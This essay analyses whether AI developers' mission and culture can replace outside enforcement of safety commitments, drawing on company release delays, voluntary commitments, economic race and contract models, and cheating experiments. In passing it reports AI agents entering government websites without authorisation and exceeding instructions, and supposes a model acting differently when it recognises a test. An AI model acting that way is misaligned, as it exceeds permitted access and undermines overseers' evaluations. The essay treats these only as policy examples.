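# Can organisational ethos substitute for external enforcement of AI safety commitments?

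## What ethos, enforcement and commercial incentives each do

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to take or refrain from a specified action to limit harm from its artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They have also promised to protect their models from theft and to hold a model back when its safeguards fall short. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into legal duties. Policymakers and researchers disagree about how far a developer's own mission and culture can ensure that it keeps these promises,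 and how far an outside body must be able to check compliance and punish breaches.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced such a decision in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A misuse classifier is a program that screens users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks exchanges that look like, for example, preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which Amodei described as a precaution and not a response to an incident (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

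Now suppose a competitor will launch a comparable model next week. The developer with the late classifier can release on schedule and repair the classifier afterwards, release to a few vetted customers, or wait. If it waits, it will lose sales and perhaps the patience of investors. Commercial pressure is the money, market position or investor support a developer loses by keeping a commitment.

### Three forces on one decision

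Organisational ethos is an organisation's stated mission together with the norms its members actually follow. Where it is strong, engineers who think the classifier is too weak say so, and their managers treat the promise as settled rather than weighing it again against the launch date. Ethos takes hold through hiring, as people who care about the mission apply and join, and through leaders' example, since staff remember whether earlier launches were delayed for safety. It also works through staff dissent. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over security concerns raised by its own researchers. Ownership rules can also protect a mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors are legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside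 shareholders' returns.

The weakness of ethos is that the people under pressure to launch also judge whether the safeguard is good enough. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release, including whether to accept any remaining risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes the clause in its comparison of developers' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

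External enforcement means checking and punishment by a body the developer does not control, such as a regulator, court or attorney general. It would penalise the developer for releasing the model with a weak classifier, or prevent the release if a regulator had the power to block it. Legislators can write the duty into a statute. Courts can impose liability, so that the developer pays the people its model harms. Independent auditors can inspect the classifier and report what they find, and attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can sue a company that misleads consumers about its safeguards. Unlike a firm's ethos, a law also binds the competitor, which relieves part of the pressure to release because the developer loses less by waiting when nobody else may launch either.

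However, enforcers depend on information, and the developer's staff will know about the weak classifier long before any official does. Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Johnson describes as "employee-like access". This provides the checking that enforcement requires, but not the penalties. Amodei has turned to legislators for those, with proposals that would let government block models that fail independent testing.

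A commercial incentive for safety is the profit a developer gains from being safe or trusted. A bank may refuse to buy a model that criminals can easily turn against it. An insurer may charge more to cover the developer's liability, or refuse to cover it. Reputation also matters to recruits. Amodei has written that when people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become "much more interested" in the practice. Such recruits strengthen Anthropic's ethos, and because talent is scarce, losing them gives rivals a commercial incentive to adopt the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

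Commercial incentives can favour caution or discourage it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the market might reward careful companies but can also produce "a race to the bottom". These incentives depend heavily on who bears the harm. If a weakly protected model helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital may never have been the developer's customer, in which case the developer's profit from preventing the attack is smaller than the good it does. Customers also cannot inspect a classifier before they buy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but emphasises regulation, which he thinks shapes market incentives in the first place. Under liability law, for example, insurers have a reason to care about developers' classifiers once courts make developers pay for harm.

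### Commitments by cost and checkability

How much a promise relies on ethos, enforcement or commercial incentives depends mainly on what the developer loses by keeping it and how easily an outsider can tell whether the developer has kept it. The table gives a rough placing, and the losses will differ between a large company and a small one.

| Commitment | Cost of keeping it | What an outsider can check |
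|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | Low: staff time and some unwelcome disclosure | Whether the report exists and when it appeared; whether it is complete is harder to tell |
| Test before release | Moderate: expert labour, and delay if the results are bad | The published results; the quality of the tests only with access to the model |
| Secure the model weights | High and continuing: restricted access, separate computing systems, slower research | Very little, unless a theft comes to light |
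| Pause release or training | Potentially the highest: lost sales and a lost lead | That no model has appeared, but seldom the reason; a training pause only from inside |

Customers and journalists can see immediately when a company fails to publish a promised report, so they can do much of the enforcing. Testing commitments are harder to verify. At the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The lapse became public because the promise was made to a government body, which knew what access it had not received.

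Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it processes information, has the model. Anthropic says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Business Today reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The figure suggests a large effort, but an outsider cannot tell how many issues remain or whether a capable thief would use them.

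A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not in place. How far anyone can check it depends on its wording. In the policy that METR reviewed, xAI said a model may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a test that the company developed with SecureBio. An evaluator with the same test could verify that. Google DeepMind accepts a model that has reached a dangerous capability if the company assesses that its safeguards have brought the risk to "an appropriate level". NVIDIA refers to mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". With wording this open, an outsider could watch the whole decision and still be unable to tell whether the company had broken its commitment.

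METR's December 2025 counts cover twelve companies. Eleven promised security measures for model weights, nine set out when they would evaluate their models, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development. Promises to pause are somewhat rarer than promises to secure weights, as one would expect given how expensive a pause would be. But security is expensive too, and nearly all the companies promised it. They may want to protect valuable property anyway, or they may find it easy to make a promise nobody can check. Twelve companies are too few to decide between these explanations.

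### Where the commitments came from

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The law firm Jones Day described them as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies agreed to test their models with internal and external experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. They did not promise to pause. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the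 market.

That promise came with the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it says it will apply. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, to agree to publish such frameworks. Under the terms in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would state which risks it considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, though they were to take advice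 from their home governments and others. Four more companies joined later.

The Seoul agreement extended the most demanding promise beyond the few developers that had already published frameworks, but it was voluntary and gave the governments no way to make anyone keep that promise.

### What "substitute" would mean

Ethos substitutes for external enforcement if a developer keeps the same commitments, under the same commercial pressure, when no outside body can compel it to. A developer that weakens a commitment before it comes due, then keeps the weaker version, has not kept the same commitment. One that keeps its commitments while it has no serious competitor has not faced the same pressure. If a developer keeps them because a regulator could fine it, enforcement is at least partly responsible.

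Even if ethos fails this test and the law remains necessary, ethos can supplement enforcement by doing what law does badly. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but leaves much of the framework's content to them, and a company with a strong ethos will write a stricter one. Staff who believe in the mission may also report breaches that an inspector would miss.

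Ethos can also serve as a stopgap until laws are passed. The White House presented the 2023 commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the Seoul promises but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. A stopgap only has to work for a while, and working for two years does not prove that it would work for ten, when the models may be more dangerous and the competition harder.

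One company passing the test would also not change how the rest of the industry behaves. Amodei, who leads the developer that has made safety most central to its public identity, considers voluntary commitments insufficient on their own and wants legally enforceable standards for every frontier developer, according to Business Today. He has also suggested that Anthropic will not hold back alone while competitors overtake it, so its restraint depends partly on theirs. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, agrees that law is needed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduced his reply to Amodei's November essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

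### Why proof is hard

Keeping a promise is little evidence of ethos when it takes little sacrifice, because a developer with no ethos would have kept it too. The evidence has to come from promises that took a large sacrifice to keep, and outsiders rarely know how large it was. Anthropic's November delay, which Amodei called "costly", is a fair example. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. New shareholders expect growth, which makes a delay more painful, but a company that has just raised that much money can also afford to wait. Scripps News noted that Anthropic had continued to release models in the preceding months. The delay was probably a real sacrifice, but its size is unknown.

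Motive is harder still to establish, because conduct that looks like ethos may come from fear of regulation. Amodei's essay appeared less than a month after midterm elections marked by a voter backlash against AI, and the leader of the incoming Democratic majority in the House had already named AI regulation a top priority. A company that expects a strict law has reason to show restraint early, to soften or shape it. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra has several possible explanations. Its researchers had raised concerns, which suggests ethos. The timing is also consistent with fear of regulation, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, and about a week after the company had paused training of its most advanced models, having disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told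 Beaumont that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A purely commercial firm might also have held it back, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product.

Some critics read even Anthropic's requests for regulation as self-interest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or to market itself through fear. Karpf pointed out that the company asking for a slowdown was winning the race. The concern could still be sincere, and a leader has a good deal to lose by stopping, but sincerity and self-interest would lead to much the same behaviour here. Mowshowitz seems about right that Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that are hard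 to see from outside.

Broken promises are easier to interpret than kept ones. If a developer abandons a commitment under pressure when nobody could compel it to comply, its ethos was too weak in that instance, whatever its motives at other times. A kept promise is evidence that ethos can substitute for enforcement only if the promise was hard to keep and neither fear of law nor ordinary commercial interest explains why the developer kept it. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. That model predates the White House commitments, so fear of regulation is a less likely explanation than it would be in 2026. But this is Amodei's own account. Anthropic had also made no public promise to wait, so the episode is evidence of restraint but leaves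 open whether the company would keep a commitment it had come to regret.

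## Economic theory: when a mission can replace a contract

Parents who pay a nursery in advance cannot write a contract that specifies how patiently the staff will treat their child. If the nursery later hires cheaper, less competent teachers, the parents may notice but would struggle to prove it to a judge. Patience is an unverifiable quality, a feature of a product or process that a court or customer cannot check well enough to enforce a promise about it. Whether a misuse classifier is good enough for a model's release is often unverifiable too. Economists have studied such promises for decades, mostly with hospitals, schools and nursing homes in mind. Some of their models support the idea that a mission can replace a contract, but their models of competition and technology races are much less encouraging.

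### Contract failure and the nonprofit form

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofit organisations exist largely because of contract failure. When customers or donors cannot hold a seller to its promises by contract, they look for a seller with less reason to cheat. A nonprofit has less reason to cheat because of the non-distribution constraint, the legal rule that it may not pay its surplus to those who control it. Its managers can still spend the surplus on better offices, longer holidays or a better product.

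Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this idea into a model that works even if the founder is selfish. She chooses nonprofit or for-profit status, sells a product at an agreed price, and only then decides how good to make it. The next small improvement in quality costs her c′(q). Poor quality also harms her in other ways, perhaps through a damaged reputation or a bad conscience, and avoiding that harm makes the same improvement worth b to her. In a for-profit firm she keeps every dollar she saves on quality, so she improves it until c′(q) = b. In a nonprofit she can spend the savings only on perquisites, and a dollar of these is worth d to her, less than a dollar of cash. She therefore improves quality until d × c′(q) = b, which happens at a higher level. If the cost of the next improvement rises in proportion to quality, and a dollar of perquisites is worth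 50 cents to her, the nonprofit's quality will be twice as high.

In the same equations, the result depends heavily on b. If b is zero, the founder loses nothing by shirking and will cut quality as far as she can under either legal form. The constraint only strengthens scruples or a concern for reputation that the founder already has.

Customers who understand this will pay a nonprofit more, so even a selfish founder might accept the limits of nonprofit status. This reasoning applies poorly to AI safety. Glaeser and Shleifer expect for-profit firms to dominate markets where customers place no value on the unverifiable quality, and many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not its developer's customers. A nonprofit developer would still have less reason than a commercial one to skimp on safeguards, but it could not charge much more for them. The founders most likely to choose nonprofit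 status would be those who care about safety themselves.

Nonprofit status protects quality only if the founder cannot convert the organisation into a for-profit firm and keep the accumulated profits. American law restricts what happens to the money after a conversion. Glaeser and Shleifer consider this protection fairly credible, although they acknowledge some abuses. They also expect very profitable activities to attract few nonprofits, because a founder who could have taken a fortune in cash gets little pleasure from more perquisites. Developers of the most capable AI systems hope for very large profits, so the theory implies that the nonprofit form will have little appeal for their founders, even though outsiders might want it most in this industry.

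Other scholars doubt that the constraint makes an organisation trustworthy. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the method of comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would personally gain from cheating, and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. According to *Agents Without Principals*, managers who answer to no shareholders can become inefficient, or spend money on activities their patrons would refuse to fund if they could see them. The managers of a nonprofit AI laboratory might, for example, spend the surplus on a larger model because they want to be first. The constraint would reduce their interest in money but not their ambition. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts contract failure as an explanation of why donors prefer nonprofits, but not of why customers do.

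Customers who buy repeatedly are also protected because they can leave. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended Glaeser and Shleifer's model to repeated dealings and found that founders prefer for-profit status where a reputation can be sustained. This is encouraging for developers that compete on trust, but it requires customers to find out when quality has fallen. A classifier that is slightly too weak, for example, may cause no visible harm for years.

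### Motivated staff and corporate culture

Most of the people who decide how carefully a model is tested are employees, who will not share in the profits as an owner does. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled a manager who needs an employee's effort but cannot observe it. The manager can offer a bonus if the project succeeds. Some employees also value success for its own sake because they share the organisation's mission. An employee's effort equals the bonus plus the value they place on success. Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the manager, and the employee has no good alternative job. An employee who cares only about money will receive a bonus of 0.3 and supply effort of 0.3. An employee who values success at 0.2 will receive a bonus of only 0.2 but supply effort of 0.4, so the manager gets more effort for less pay.

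This matters for safety because managers cannot easily tell how hard an engineer tried to get round a safeguard. But the result depends on employee and manager caring about the same mission. An engineer who joined to prevent misuse and one who joined to speed up medical research may be equally devoted to the company, but the second may see a six-week delay as a betrayal of its purpose. Besley and Ghatak also warn that a close match between staff and mission can make an organisation conservative and hard to change. Some conservatism may be welcome if the mission is caution.

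When commercial employers become more productive and offer more, a mission-driven organisation may have to raise its own incentive pay to keep staff, though it can still pay less than they do. If it uses shares or bonuses tied to revenue, employees gain a personal interest in the launch. Employees also need some assurance that the mission will not change after they join, and Besley and Ghatak suggest a board of trustees to guard against this.

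Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, addressed a different weakness of contracts: nobody can foresee every case. An AI developer's safety policy might specify what to do if a model can help make a pathogen but have no rule for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In Kreps's account, a corporate culture is partly a principle simple enough for people to apply to cases nobody anticipated, and partly the way a firm teaches and communicates that principle. If everyone knows that the developer holds a model back when in doubt, staff can act on that principle in the unforeseen case and outsiders can judge whether the company kept to it.

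Managers who expect to leave soon might still abuse the firm's good name for a quick gain. The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2010) describe how Kreps dealt with this. An owner buys the firm's name and can later sell it for the same price, but if she has abused it, the name is worthless. Even an owner who plans to leave soon therefore has a reason to honour the firm's principle. This works only if buyers can recognise abuse, and Kreps wrote that economics still lacked a framework for dealing with the unforeseen. His theory explains why a culture can be valuable to a firm, but not whether the principle in that culture will be a cautious one.

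### Why regulators face the same difficulty

Where contracts fail, regulation may fail for the same reason. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the difficulty is that a judge cannot verify that a firm has broken a promise, not necessarily that customers are ignorant. In one of their examples, a nursing home sedates residents to keep them quiet. Relatives might well detect this but be unable to prove it to a judge, and an official who wants to fine the home needs much the same proof. A phrase such as Google DeepMind's "appropriate level" of risk would be no easier to check in a statute than in a company policy.

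If a regulator penalises only what it can measure, a developer could pass the specified test and neglect the dangers that the test omits. Glaeser and Shleifer infer that governments that are particularly bad at monitoring contracts will tend to deal with nonprofits, since they have reason to care who does the work that they cannot check.

This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for ethos, but verifiability is a matter of degree, and governments can change it. A customer cannot demand a developer's internal test results, but a regulator with the right legal powers can, and it can also question staff and hire specialists to repeat the tests. External enforcement is therefore most useful where inspection can make a vague promise checkable, while ethos matters more for whatever inspection leaves unclear.

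### Competition and the price of ethics

Three years after his paper on nonprofits, Shleifer published a bleaker analysis, *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). It considers child labour, corruption, excessive executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities, and treats ethical conduct as something people pay for. When unethical conduct cuts costs, competition drives down prices and entrepreneurs' incomes, which makes entrepreneurs less willing to pay for ethical conduct. An employer may dislike child labour and still use it because her rivals do. First Things' *Does Economic Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* summarises the argument as saying that once one firm adopts such a practice, others must follow even if the people who control them think it wrong.

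Shleifer thinks that competition may be good for ethics in the long run, because it promotes growth, and people behave more ethically as they get richer. That is limited comfort if a single failure could do irreversible harm before the benefits of growth arrive. His short-run mechanism, which works through falling incomes, also fits AI imperfectly, because several leading developers have abundant capital and fast-growing revenue. They are more likely to cut corners to win a large prize than to survive.

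### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a competition for such a prize, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

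A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking in winning the race. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The equilibrium is the safety level at which the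 gain equals the loss, s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

Two teams with μ = 1 and the greatest enmity each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team takes risks because it expects the other to do so, even though it would lose everything in a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster for this and other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

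| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the danger in every column. More rivals usually increase it, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. But more rivals can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the danger slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

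Knowledge can also raise the risk, a result the paper describes as surprising. A team that discovers it is weak has reason to take more risk. When all teams know each other's capabilities, how much precaution the leader takes depends on its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so a leader that is barely ahead takes few precautions. At e = 0.5, however, the table shows less danger when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. The knowledge here concerns how close a rival is to winning, so these results don't support hiding safeguards from inspectors.

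Ethos enters the model mainly through enmity. A team whose mission is for AI to be built safely, no matter who builds it, has e = 0 and takes every precaution. But a strong mission could also make enmity high. A developer that believes its rivals are careless or have bad values will see their victory as a calamity, and it may cut its own precautions to keep them from winning.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their model can also be used to work out what a single conscientious developer achieves. Take two teams with μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. One has no enmity (e = 0) and chooses complete safety, while the other has e = 1. Because its rival cuts no precautions, the second team needs to cut fewer of its own, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. It wins two races in three, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.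 In this small example, one team's ethos protects the public considerably, but that team usually loses, which may make investors harder to find.

### A worked illustration

The considerations so far can be put into a single inequality. A developer keeps a commitment if

M + R + pF ≥ G,

where M is the value it puts on keeping its word, R is the reputational gain from doing so, p is the chance of being punished for a breach, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from breaking the commitment. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration, and one can think of them as millions of dollars.

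Suppose a developer would gain G = 100 by breaking a safety commitment, while ethos (M = 60) and reputation (R = 10) together offset 70 of that gain. If the chance of punishment is p = 0.3, the penalty must be at least 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 to cover the remaining 30. Then a rival launches a comparable model, and every week of delay loses customers, so G rises to 200. The developer is as sincere as before, but the gap is now 130 and the penalty must be at least about 433. The required penalty more than quadruples when the gain doubles because ethos and reputation stay the same.

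With no penalty, the developer breaks the commitment in both cases. It would need an M of at least 90 to resist the first temptation and 190 to resist the second. Ethos can therefore substitute for enforcement in this scheme, provided it is strong enough for the largest temptation the developer will face.

Investors can lower the typical leading developer's M even if every founder stays as scrupulous as when she started. Suppose one developer has M = 60 and another has M = 20, and investors prefer the second because it launches sooner. The second raises more money, hires more people and builds the leading models, until the typical leading developer has an M of 20. The penalty needed is then about 233 when G is 100, and about 567 after a rival's launch.

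Enforcement can work through more than the size of the fine. Better inspection that raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 would halve every penalty above, and a rule that also stops the rival from launching would keep G at 100. Fines are limited by what a company can pay. The calculation also assumes that introducing a fine leaves M unchanged, but some psychologists and economists expect crowding out, in which fines, pay or monitoring weaken people's own motive.

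### Voluntary promises with sanctions

Fining every risky act could also do harm if some of the risks were worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) explores this concern with a model in which two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Safe development costs extra and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development has no extra cost and moves at a higher speed, s. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy more successful strategies, so the model tracks which strategies spread through a population.

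When unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, under the formulas developers choose safety on their own if the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Between about 33% and 78%, the group would do better with safe development, but unsafe development spreads. Below 33%, the group does better when developers take the risk, because innovation arrives sooner. A regulator that punished all unsafe development would help in the middle range and do harm in the lowest, and it may not know which range applies until the technology is in wide use.

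Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise safety. If both promise and one cheats, the other developer or an outside institution can slow the cheater down. Nobody punishes a developer that openly declined to promise. In the simulations, this arrangement reduced unsafe development in the middle range without reducing useful risk-taking in the lowest range. One successful strategy was to promise, behave safely if the other developer also promised, punish cheating, and take risks if the other developer refused to promise. This strategy resembles the conditional restraint that Amodei has suggested for Anthropic.

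The title of the paper might suggest that voluntary promises can replace enforcement, but in the model developers are free only to decide whether to promise. Once they have promised, sanctions apply. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers go on making promises and breaking them. The results also rest on strong assumptions:

- Developers can easily identify a breach, which is unrealistic for secured model weights or an internal pause.
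- They have some effective means of punishing one another. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation, but a customer may not care.
- A disaster costs the unsafe developer its winnings, and the payoffs include no harm to bystanders.

The main limitation of the case against regulation is that it leaves out bystanders. If a disaster also injures people who have no stake in the race, a 20% risk that looks worthwhile to the two developers may be far too high for everyone else. Unsafe development would then be desirable over a narrower range, so a strict rule could do less damage.

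Han and colleagues also compare AI with vaccines. A vaccine developer cannot collect the prize until it has shown the authorities that its product is safe, whereas an AI developer can usually release its system without doing so. Requiring approval before release would reduce the gain from cutting corners on safety, and it does not depend on catching the developer afterwards.

### How far the models can be trusted

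Glaeser and Shleifer show that even a selfish founder may have reason to give up profits, and Armstrong and colleagues show that teams which all fear a disaster can still cause one. These conclusions follow from the models' assumptions, but neither result establishes how common the situation is. The percentages in the table above are not forecasts, and most would fall sharply if skill mattered more than risk-taking. Nobody has measured the relative importance of skill and risk-taking for real AI developers, the enmity between them, or how much any of them values keeping its word.

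The models also simplify the people involved. Besley and Ghatak take each employee's motivation as given, so their model cannot show whether years of commercial success would weaken it. In the race models, each developer has a single set of preferences, although a chief executive, a safety team and a group of investors may want different things from the same launch.

Empirical studies will not always answer the questions that theory leaves open. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that if quality is too hard for a court to verify, researchers will have trouble measuring it too. A study that finds no difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals may have measured only the aspects of care that both kinds could have promised in a contract.

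## Laboratory experiments on norms, competition and fines

Even when researchers cannot tell whether an organisation has cut corners, they can measure cheating in experiments with coin tosses. If a hundred people each toss a coin ten times in private and together report 580 wins out of 1,000, some of them have almost certainly lied, although nobody can say who. Experiments like this change one circumstance at a time, for example by reminding participants of their employer, introducing a rival or imposing a fine, and measure whether conduct changes. They can therefore test how steady people's motives are, which most of the economic models took as given.

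### Bankers and the coin toss

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), used coin tosses to test whether a bank's culture makes its staff dishonest. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked 61 of them, chosen at random, seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them. The other 67 answered unrelated questions, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times and reported the results online. Each win was worth about $20, but participants collected their winnings only if they at least matched those of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. This rule was meant to imitate the competition in banking.

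Cohn and colleagues reasoned that people have several identities, each with its own norms, and tend to follow the norms of whichever identity is on their mind. If the bank's norms tolerate dishonesty, reminding bankers of their job should make them more dishonest. Bankers who got no reminder reported 51.6% wins, which honest people could easily get by chance. Those who got one reported 58.2%, which implies they misreported about 16% of their losing tosses. Similar reminders had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries, nor did questions about banking on 222 students. Cohn and colleagues therefore blamed the culture of banking rather than thoughts of work or money in general.

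In *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, Collins (2022) points to the supplementary figures, where employees from other industries reported 59.8% wins and students 57.9% without any reminder. The only honest group was therefore the bankers who had not been reminded of their jobs. Collins regards the original interpretation as an attempt to explain noise, and takes the same view of the alternative, that bankers are unusually honest people whom the reminder brings down to everyone else's level.

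*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with much larger samples. The table gives the average number of wins reported out of ten.

| Bank | Participants | No reminder of work | Reminder of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original international bank | 128 | 5.16 | 5.82 |
| Asia Pacific commercial bank | 620 | 5.30 | 5.40 |
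| Middle Eastern commercial bank | 148 | 5.49 | 5.69 |

The reminder had no statistically significant effect in either new bank. Its effect in the two banks together, calculated from the published averages and spreads, was probably between −0.1 and 0.4 of a toss. The same calculation for the original bank gives a range from almost nothing to 1.3 tosses. An effect as large as the original estimate is therefore unlikely in the new banks, but that estimate is so imprecise that the two studies do not clearly contradict each other.

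The new banks may also have been unusual. Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) reported a reply from Cohn and colleagues, who argued that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to volunteer. The bank they had studied had been through several high-profile legal disputes. A study of AI developers would have the same problem, since the developers most confident in their culture have the least to fear from letting researchers in.

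A smaller difference was that, in the Middle East, a word puzzle meant to check whether the reminder had worked showed no effect, perhaps because the puzzle was better suited to investment bankers. Only two of the 71 reminded participants completed "_ _ock" as "stock", while 47 wrote "clock".

The banker experiments are weak evidence that workplace norms change conduct, and they tested only whether a culture can make people behave worse. Cohn and colleagues recommended a professional oath, ethics training and reminders for banks, but their experiment did not test whether any of these would make bankers more honest. The experiments also relied on a few survey questions, which are a poor substitute for time spent in a workplace. As Collins points out, months among colleagues could change a person's behaviour even if a brief reminder does nothing.

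### Markets and competition

Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in *Morals and Markets* (2013), measured moral values by having participants choose between taking €10 and saving a laboratory mouse from being killed. Participants first watched a video of how the mouse would be killed. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% accepted the death for €10 or less, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less at least once.

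Falk's explanation, in the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), is that where there are many buyers and sellers, people can tell themselves that "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." An AI developer deciding whether to delay a model can make the same excuse, and it may well be right that a rival would release one anyway.

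Other economists disputed the result. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the data support the opposite interpretation. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people who decided alone did so only once, whereas the traders had ten rounds. Repetition, rather than the market, might therefore explain the difference in conduct.

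To separate the two explanations, the experimenters ran all four combinations with students in Zurich. Participants could divide 20 Swiss francs with a partner, or leave the money and have the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. In the market version both partners bargained, and in the other version one partner decided for both. The table gives the share of people willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

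| | No market | Market |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds, at least once | 69.4% | 74.5% |

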